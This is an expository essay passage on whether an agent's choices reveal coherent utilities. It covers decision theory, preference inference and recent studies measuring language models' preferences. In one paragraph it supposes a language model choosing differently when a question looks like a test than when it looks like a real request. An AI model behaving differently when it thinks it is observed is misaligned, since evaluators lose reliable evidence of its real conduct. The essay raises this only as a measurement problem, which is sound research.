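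The same trick removes cycles. Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff. If "Cardiff when the alternative was Bangkok" and "Cardiff when the alternative was Amsterdam" are different outcomes, and the other cities are split the same way, there are six outcomes and none appears in more than one question. Every possible set of answers then fits a utility function, so the test rules nothing out. Without the split, the test rules out almost all sets of answers even in a small experiment. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and only about one in 9.7 million ways of answering them is free of cycles.

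Splitting outcomes makes it harder to infer utilities from choices, because the vNM theorem requires preferences over every lottery that can be built from the outcomes. One such lottery gives "nothing, after passing up a sure million" for certain, to someone who never had a sure million to pass up. No experimenter could offer that lottery, so the agent's utilities would rest partly on comparisons that no choice could reveal.

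John Broome defended transitivity by describing outcomes more fully, but he recognised that if outcomes could be distinguished without limit, no choices could violate the axioms. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok on Tuesdays and Bangkok to Cardiff on Wednesdays is inconsistent unless something about the day gives a reason for the change. Someone who makes the Allais choices is consistent only if it is reasonable to mind a loss more after turning down a certainty.

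An agent's choices can't settle what is reasonable, so someone has to judge. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky discusses the same case and grants that a person may value the feeling of certainty. He then asks whether a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a good chance at another $4 million. This is a question about what is worth wanting, and a person could answer yes.

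An observer judging people's choices can draw on shared experience of regret, courtesy and superstition, but has much less to go on with an unfamiliar mind. Suppose a language model picks whichever of Bangkok and Cardiff is listed first. Most observers would refuse to treat "Bangkok, listed first" as a separate outcome, because the order of a list gives nobody a reason to prefer a city. But suppose the model chooses differently depending on whether a question looks like a test or a real request. It might be reacting meaninglessly to the wording, or it might be responding to a difference in what its answer will bring about. An observer who knew which could apply Broome's rule correctly, but can't tell from the choices alone. Observers can therefore use the rule to reject absurd distinctions between outcomes, but not to confirm the distinctions that matter most in testing an AI.

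### The last apple

Amartya Sen showed in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) how easily an observer can misread even a person's choices. A dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. No ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, because adding a second apple should not make her want the first one more. Her behaviour is still easy to understand, since she would like an apple but does not want to take the last one.

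Her choice depends on the menu, the full set of options on offer, as well as on each option itself. An observer who knows about table manners will treat "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" as different options, which Broome's rule permits. An observer from a place with no such custom would record a violation. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

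Forced choices between two options keep the size of the menu constant, but they do not avoid this problem, because the rejected option is still on the menu and can change what taking the other one means. A questionnaire of only pairs will never include the two-apple bowl that would have explained the guest's refusal.

### A goal and a way of planning

Even with a fixed and sensible list of outcomes, an observer still can't see an agent's goal directly. The observer sees only behaviour, which depends on both the goal and the agent's way of acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this way of acting a planner. A planner turns a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, into a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

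Take an agent that can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. It either wants tea more or wants coffee more, and there are four possible planners:

| Planner | What it takes if it wants tea | What it takes if it wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Takes what it wants most | tea | coffee |
| Takes what it wants least | coffee | tea |
| Takes tea regardless | tea | tea |
| Takes coffee regardless | coffee | coffee |

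Four of the eight combinations produce an agent that takes tea. The agent wants tea in two of them and coffee in the other two, so seeing it take tea rules out half the combinations but gives no evidence about which drink it wants.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help. If someone swaps the cups and the agent still takes tea, that rules out a habit of reaching to the left, but all four combinations remain possible. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general, even for an observer who already knows the agent's entire policy. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

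Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not favour the sensible pair of planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. An agent that avoids coffee could dislike it, or it could want coffee and always do the opposite of what it wants. Reversing the goal in any explanation, and reversing the planner so that it does as badly as possible, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

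Some absurd explanations are even shorter. One is a planner that has no goals and carries out the policy. Another is a planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. This second explanation applies Shah's construction to actions one at a time. Both are close to the shortest explanations possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these contain almost nothing else.

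A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number shifts what that person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with arguments but do not prove it. One of their arguments is that people disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a 1974 study of the Allais choices by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

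The difference between the tea lover and the contrary coffee lover doesn't affect predictions of which drink the agent takes, but it matters if someone acts on the agent's behalf or changes how it plans. If someone corrects the contrary agent's "mistake", it will start taking coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that if the goal could be anything, then whatever a helper does, some goal makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible. They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are judgments about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Revealed preference tests already contain a strong assumption of this kind, that the agent picks the option it prefers.

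### Fixing the outcomes before the test

The most direct reply to Shah is to fix the list of outcomes in advance. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers an agent that acts in a deterministic world and values only the state of that world at some final time, regardless of how the agent got there.

An agent's choices can fail the test if utility depends only on the final outcome. Suppose a robot can leave a building by a red door or a blue door. Starting from the kitchen it takes the red door, and starting from the hall it takes the blue one, though both were open to it each time. The two choices conflict if only the exit door matters, but not if each step can carry its own reward. A comment on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* argues more generally that any policy can count as optimal when a payoff is allowed at every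 moment, and that such payoffs have nothing to do with long-range goals.

The drawback is that the tester may choose the wrong list. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a measure that can reveal this problem. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by supposing that the agent pursues a goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, where pure chance scores 0 and a mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69.

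The score depends on which variables the goal may concern. It is informative when the goal concerns the cheese, but when it concerns the mouse's own movements, any agent with a fixed policy gets the maximum score, given a wide enough choice of utility functions. This is the same problem as with the twitching robot, and it is why MacDermott and colleagues warn that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. An agent can also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something the tester did not think to include. As in the tea and coffee problem, the basic measure gives the same score to an agent that does as badly as possible at a goal and one that does as well as possible.

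### Penalising complicated utility functions

Another reply is to allow any utility function but give less credit for contrived ones. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) quantifies this idea using small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions in each state, which gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. Each policy is optimal for some reward function, as Shah's argument implies. Any given policy is optimal for only a small fraction of reward functions, but that fraction is larger for some policies than for others.

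Their measure compares two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random, by drawing a number between −1 and 1 for every possible move, and then finds a policy that is optimal for it. The coherence of a policy π is

C(π) = P(π, if drawn by way of a reward function) / P(π, if drawn directly)

A policy that turned up once in 100,000 draws of a reward function, but only about once in a million draws of a policy directly, would have a coherence of about 10. A variant favours simple goals by assigning rewards to only some of the moves and leaving the rest at zero.

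These probabilities are too small to estimate by counting, so the researchers trained a classifier, a program that estimates the probability q that a given policy came from a reward function rather than being random. They generated 10,000 worlds. In half of them, they placed rewards on some of the moves and solved for the best policy, and in the other half they used random policies. If the two kinds of policy are equally common and the classifier's estimate is correct, a policy's coherence is q/(1−q), so a q of 0.9 means a coherence of 9.

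The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies generated from rewards did this less, and they passed through states with more ways out. Xu, Ngo and Soto read this as a sign that coherent policies keep their options open and travel to reach valuable places. The pattern makes sense, and a randomly twitching robot would not usually show it.

The results are fragile, however. All of these worlds let the agent stay where it was in every state. In less structured worlds, the researchers drew 10,000 reward functions and found that the optimal policies were spread almost evenly, with none appearing more than a few times, so having a goal left hardly any trace in behaviour. The classifiers also failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every move, so the part of the measure meant to capture simplicity had no detectable effect.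 The method also assumes that the agent plans well, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns agents whose planning is unknown, does not apply to it.

*Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, a follow-up from April 2024, used a larger environment, where a simulated taxi picks up and delivers passengers. The classifier learned from 50 policies trained on rewards for final states only and 50 trained on rewards for every move. Its ratings of new policies matched the researchers' intuitions. For example, it rated competent drivers as more coherent than the same drivers with 70 to 80 of their actions scrambled. But the ratings began to fall once policies had trained on the real task for more than about 10,000 episodes. Practice presumably does not make a driver less goal-directed, so the ratings probably reflected something about the training length of the classifier's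 own examples, which was 1,000 episodes each.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) applied the idea to a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B from 2023. Versions of the model were trained on mathematics problems, with feedback on either one random token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer or every token. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It also placed models with feedback on ten tokens between them. This shows that the sparseness of training feedback can be detected in a model's internal activity. It is only weak evidence about goals, because the experiment did not test the proposed analogy between sparse feedback and a simple goal.

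### Predicting new choices

A third reply is to fit the utility function to some of an agent's choices and then measure its held-out accuracy, the share of the remaining choices that it predicts correctly. Shah's construction fails this test because it fits any later choices equally well. After ten answers to two-way questions, the next ten could go 1,024 ways, and for each of them some utility function over histories fits all twenty answers. A utility function over three holidays, by contrast, can make a prediction about the next answer that turns out to be wrong.

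An observer can also choose how to distinguish outcomes by testing which distinctions help predict the agent's other choices. An observer who has never heard of table manners could distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of several, and find that the same distinction predicts what the guest does with the last biscuit and the last empty chair. Distinguishing apples by the day of the week would not help predict these choices. For an unfamiliar mind, this method is easier to apply than Broome's rule because the observer needs no prior view of what the agent could reasonably care about.

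Held-out accuracy tests whether a distinction between outcomes helps predict choices, whereas Broome's rule tests whether it justifies a preference. If a language model reliably favours whichever option comes first, including "listed first" in the list of outcomes improves the predictions, just as including a preference for Cardiff can. Broome's rule would exclude "listed first" as arbitrary.

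## The view that large language models already have measurable utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 23 language models thousands of forced choices and fitted a utility to every outcome. For the more capable models, these utilities correctly predicted most of the choices held out from the fitting. The group concluded that large language models already have value systems that researchers can measure. This claim is about the models themselves as well as their recorded choices.

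### From answers to utilities

The experiment used 500 outcomes, each a short description of a state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, the language model was told to choose which of two outcomes it would prefer and to answer only "A" or "B".

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each one. They sampled the answers independently, so the model could not see its earlier answers.

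Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders because some models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model repeats a letter to express indifference when the format gives it no other way. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

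The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs of outcomes, or 7%. They began with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and used the answers to fit provisional utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes whose utilities seemed close and which had appeared in few questions.

The final fit gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which measures its spread. It is a random utility model of a type named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. For each choice, it supposes, the agent draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

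P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the agent should choose x 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the 1,000 means and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. To check the fit, the researchers drew other pairs at random and compared the predicted favourite with the one the language model had picked more often.

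### Results by capability

The 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. All date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. For comparison, they ran their method on a program that answered at random.

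| | GPT-4o | Random answers | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.87 |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% | −0.79 (for its logarithm) |
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.76 |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. For the largest models, the group estimates that the chance of a cycle is below 1%.

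GPT-4o would fail an exact test of the axioms because its answers contain some cycles. The case for measurable utilities therefore depends on treating these cycles as noise around a stable ranking.

The ranking did not depend much on surface details. The group repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wordings and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs, and the fitted utilities correlated strongly each time. A later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), questions whether such utilities motivate behaviour, but it also found that utility rose almost without exception with the number of people or animals saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment setting can change how it ranks countries.

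### The utility of a lottery

The results so far concern sure outcomes. Complete and transitive preferences over these require only a ranking, which any numbers in the right order can represent. Expected utility also requires the right spacing between the numbers. In the Thurstone model, the spacing comes from how often the language model chose one outcome over the other. Two outcomes that it always ranks the same way end up further apart, relative to the spread of their modeled utilities, than two that it ranks sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

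Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether this spacing fits choices under risk, which is the closest they come to testing the vNM theorem. They offered lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as they would for any other outcome. They then compared that utility with the probability-weighted sum of the prizes' utilities. Suppose the fitted utilities are −0.4 for receiving nothing and 0.6 for receiving $100. The lottery should then have a utility of 0.1, so if the model's choices give it 0.3, the error is 0.2.

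The average error was smaller for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and MMLU score. The correlation was −0.68 when the question described an uncertain event without giving probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances.

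If the error were zero for every lottery, the model's preferences would satisfy all four vNM axioms. A falling average error shows only that more capable models come closer to this. An agent could also satisfy independence perfectly and still show an error if its answers did not vary in the way the bell curves assume. Because the test is stricter than the axioms, a good match is more impressive, but a poor match is harder to interpret, since it could come from violating the axioms or from answers that don't fit the bell curves.

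The study directly tested only one of the four axioms, transitivity, by sampling triples of outcomes. Its evidence on independence comes entirely from how well the utilities of lotteries match the expected utilities of their outcomes. It used confidence as a proxy for completeness, which forced choices can't test. It did not test continuity.

### A questionnaire on all four axioms

The questionnaire that Tak and colleagues published in January 2026 lets the model answer "Indifferent". The scoring works as follows:

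- **Completeness:** the model sees the same two options in both orders, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and passes if it picks the same one each time.
- **Transitivity:** the model compares all three pairs from a set of three options and passes if its answers form no cycle. One set contains telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth at the cost of a life, and staying silent at the same cost.
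- **Continuity:** the model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the model should switch to the lottery once and never switch back.
- **Independence:** the model compares two lotteries, then compares them again after the researchers have mixed the same third lottery into both. It passes if its preference stays the same.

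Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered at once. The researchers also steered models towards emotions such as fear and anger, either by instruction or by altering their internal activity, but this lowered compliance only modestly. They conclude that reasoning models have more stable and consistent preferences. Andrews, summarising the study, mentions both the improvement and widespread violations.

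The study supports the view that coherence rises with capability, but some of the scores measure something other than the model's own preferences. The sample items for continuity and independence tell the model to maximise its monetary gain, so it can work out the right answer by arithmetic, which is easier if it reasons first. An agent would also pass the continuity item if it refused any chance of ending up with only $10, however small, and took the lottery only when $30 was certain, even though that agent violates continuity. An agent that switched back and forth would fail the item, but it would be violating independence.

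If a model shows a position effect by answering A in both orders, Tak and colleagues count a violation of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, count indifference. The stricter scoring is reasonable for Tak and colleagues' item because the model could have answered "Indifferent".

Tak and colleagues also found a failure outside the questionnaire. With reasoning enabled, the small model Qwen3-4B gave lower prices for selling an item than for buying it. Acting on those prices would expose it to a money pump.

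### Choices between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models available in June 2026, all answering without reasoning first. Each question offered investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model replied with a single letter.

To produce that letter, a language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is identical to a random utility model in which the scores are average utilities. The result holds for any scores, so it is not by itself evidence of stable preferences. That evidence has to come from comparing scores across different questions, and Buchanan and Foster devised six measures for this. The table gives three of them, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

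| Model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Equal treatment of identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.269 |
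| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.000 |

Transitivity was high. Buchanan and Foster report a range of 0.957 to 1.000, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Every model also gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk.

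Independence of irrelevant alternatives was much weaker. Despite the name, it is a different condition from vNM independence. Suppose an agent picks Cardiff over Bangkok with odds of four to one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds to stay at four to one when a third, clearly worse city is added to the menu. Under vNM independence, the menu still has two options, and mixing the same third lottery into both in equal proportion must not change which one the agent prefers.

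The score for one comparison is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds changed. If the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, r is 2 and the score is 0.67. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change. Such a shift breaks no vNM axiom as long as the agent's favourite stays the same, and Buchanan and Foster report that the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences. But it is a problem for utilities like those in *Utility Engineering*, whose spacing comes from how often a model picks each option. If an irrelevant option can change those frequencies, the ranking of the options is more reliable than the distances between their utilities.

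The last column shows the results when A and B were the same portfolio. Most models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this makes no difference to the user, since the portfolio is the same either way. They corrected for position in the other tests by presenting the options in both orders.

They then fitted a simple utility function to the choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

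Here μ is a portfolio's expected return, σ is its standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. This function is a special case of expected utility. All 12 models had a positive β, and for the seven whose internal scores were available, the function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps between scores. As a check, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new questions, their method recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. This is good evidence that the method can measure a model's utility function when it has one, at least for options described by two numbers.

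### Why chance is a poor explanation

A model could answer confidently and still have no overall ranking if each pair had its own fixed but arbitrary answer. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that confidence alone can't rule this out, so their argument relies on the answers being consistent with one another. The models answered each question separately, so they couldn't have remembered earlier answers and tried to match them, as a person filling in a questionnaire might.

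With 500 outcomes, fewer than one in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the possible sets of answers has no cycles. GPT-4o's answers contained some cycles, but utilities fitted to its other choices predicted 92% of its held-out choices. If 100 choices were coin tosses, the chance of correctly predicting at least 92 of them would be less than one in a quintillion.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a linear probe to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it read a description of that outcome. The predicted utilities matched the choices of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters barely better than chance, but for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted to the choices themselves.

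This evidence makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but others remain, including the format of the questions and the presence of outcomes with an obvious order. The models might also have learned a common ranking from their training text. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. They think the utilities are no less real for this, because they see far more structure in a ranking of hundreds of unrelated outcomes than in a collection of biases, and because a model can act on the ranking wherever it came from.

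"Utility Engineering" concludes that developers should examine and change these utilities directly, as well as training models to give acceptable answers. In a first attempt, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of the training. This shows that training can change the model's choices, but it is weaker evidence that the training changed an underlying value system, because the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

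## The view that the method of asking creates the coherence it finds

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* all came from forced choices between two outcomes. Critics argue that this format created some of the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues attributed to the models. Psychologists raised a similar doubt about people in 1971, when they found that a person could choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the rejected bet.

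### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first picked the bet they would rather play in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each bet.

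An agent with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet it chose. The students picked the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they picked the riskier bet, they priced it higher 94% of the time. Knowing which bet a student chose therefore helped very little in predicting which one they would price higher.

Indifference between the bets doesn't explain the reversals. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had picked, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Among those who picked the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 for students who later reversed and 3.06 for those who did not.

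Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize relative to the safer bet's, the more students offered a higher price for the riskier bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

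In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real winnings. They made each choice three times, and before the third time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still put a higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott report experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, as Collins and James (2015) recount. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, identifies two apparent explanations. Either people's preferences are intransitive, or people violate procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of asking about the same preference produce the same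 ranking.

### A payment procedure that assumes independence

Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, found another possibility in how experimenters encourage agents to name honest prices. In the usual procedure, the agent owns a bet and names a selling price. The experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least the named price, the agent sells the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise, the agent plays the bet. The agent seems to gain nothing by naming a false price, because the price determines only whether the agent sells, not how much it receives for the bet.

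Suppose, however, that an agent is especially wary of bad outcomes. It values a lottery by multiplying each step up from one possible payoff to the next by the square of the chance of getting at least the higher payoff, then adding the results, starting from $0. It therefore values a 50% chance of $16 the same as $4 for certain, since 16 × 0.5² = 4. Because each lottery gets a single number, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

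| Lottery | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| $5 for certain | 5.00 |
| 95% chance of $5 (the safer bet) | 4.51 |
| 50% chance of $16 (the riskier bet) | 4.00 |
| Coin toss between $5 and $15 | 7.50 |
| Coin toss between the riskier bet and $15 | 8.50 |

In a direct choice, the agent takes the safer bet. Suppose it owns the riskier bet and will receive a random offer of either $5 or $15, with equal chances. If it names its true price of $4, it will sell at either offer, which amounts to a coin toss between $5 and $15. If it names $10, it will sell at $15 but play the bet if the offer is $5. The table shows that it prefers the second arrangement, so it names a price above $5.

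The agent would never price the safer bet above $5, because it could then be left holding a bet that pays at most $5 when it could have had $5 for certain. It therefore chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher, even though its preferences are transitive.

The agent violates independence because it prefers $5 to the riskier bet but reverses that preference when each is mixed with an even chance of $15. If it satisfied independence, it would ignore the $15, which it gets on the same coin toss either way, and name its true price. Karni and Safra proved that the procedure used in many of these experiments reveals an agent's true prices if and only if the agent maximises expected utility. An experimenter who uses such prices to test the vNM axioms is therefore assuming independence, which is one of those axioms.

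Karni and Safra (1984), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Theory of Choice Under Risk*, had concluded that no experiment could overcome this difficulty. A related problem arises when experimenters ask many questions and pay out on one picked at random, because an agent that violates independence may treat all its answers as one large lottery. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, list this practice among the proposed explanations of preference reversals. Asking each person a single question with a real payoff avoids the problem, but one answer can't show whether that person's choices are consistent.

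The argument about measurement is sound, but it explains most reversals poorly. In the 1971 experiment with 173 students, nobody played the bets or received a payment that depended on a price, yet reversals were more common than in the experiment with real winnings. According to *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, later experiments contradicted several explanations of this type, including Karni and Safra's.

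Language models usually answer hypothetical questions in separate conversations, so this circularity does not affect them. But forcing them to choose similarly assumes that their preferences are complete.

### Country rankings with and without a neutral answer

A widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was partly responsible. In a study from March 2025, they asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and three times each. One version of the question used a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country at least slightly. The other used a five-point scale with "No preference" as its midpoint.

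GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose the midpoint for every pair, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and do not reveal stable internal preferences.

The experiment shows that a ranking obtained by forced choice need not appear when the model has another way to answer. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o has no preference between countries, because developers train models to treat people equally, and a model can express that norm only if the options include it. The answer format may therefore have shaped the neutral result as much as forced choice shaped the ranking. The two studies also did not measure exactly the same thing. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale, whereas Mazeika and colleagues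 calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another.

The result does not violate the axioms either. An agent that is indifferent among all 11 countries can be vNM-coherent, and if forced to choose, it may break the ties in any way. But the fitted utilities would then describe how the model breaks ties instead of what it values.

Khan and colleagues found format effects in other tasks too. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. For three of the six cultural dimensions, asking which letter was better gave significantly different results from asking for a separate rating of each. This resembles the difference between choosing and pricing in the 1971 experiments.

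### Ladders of graded outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the forced choice but changed the outcomes. If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it doesn't, its preferences form a cycle, since it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

Their June 2026 study started from outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven rungs. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from the deepest slump to the mildest. The researchers excluded outcomes that varied only in quantity, such as a sum of money, and ones without agreement on which direction is better, such as growth in the number of followers of a particular religion. They checked 146 ladders and kept 100.

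They then tested 16 model configurations in two ways. In the first test, a model compared the rungs of each ladder with one another. In the second, it compared every rung with 30 fixed statements about other subjects, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. That made about 420,000 questions per configuration. For each ladder and each outside statement, the researchers plotted how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each of the seven rungs. A curve passed if it never fell from one rung to the next.

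When the models compared rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the curves against outside statements never fell. This share ranged from 10.1% for the GLM-4.5 base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of language models.

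Six of the models were tested both with and without reasoning before each answer. The table also shows how many of their curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, no reasoning | Never fell, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
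| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning improved all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points. It made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 (8B) and a three-billion-parameter Ministral model, neither of which can reason before answering, scored about as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. This conflicts with the finding in *Utility Engineering* that coherence rises with capability. But companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may itself make a model more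 coherent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Part of the gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves. A model that rejects all seven rungs in favour of an outside statement produces a flat line at zero, which passes because it never falls. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for curves that never fell, but also the flattest average curve and the fewest upward trends. A high score can therefore mean either that the model ordered the rungs consistently or that the rungs rarely affected its choice.

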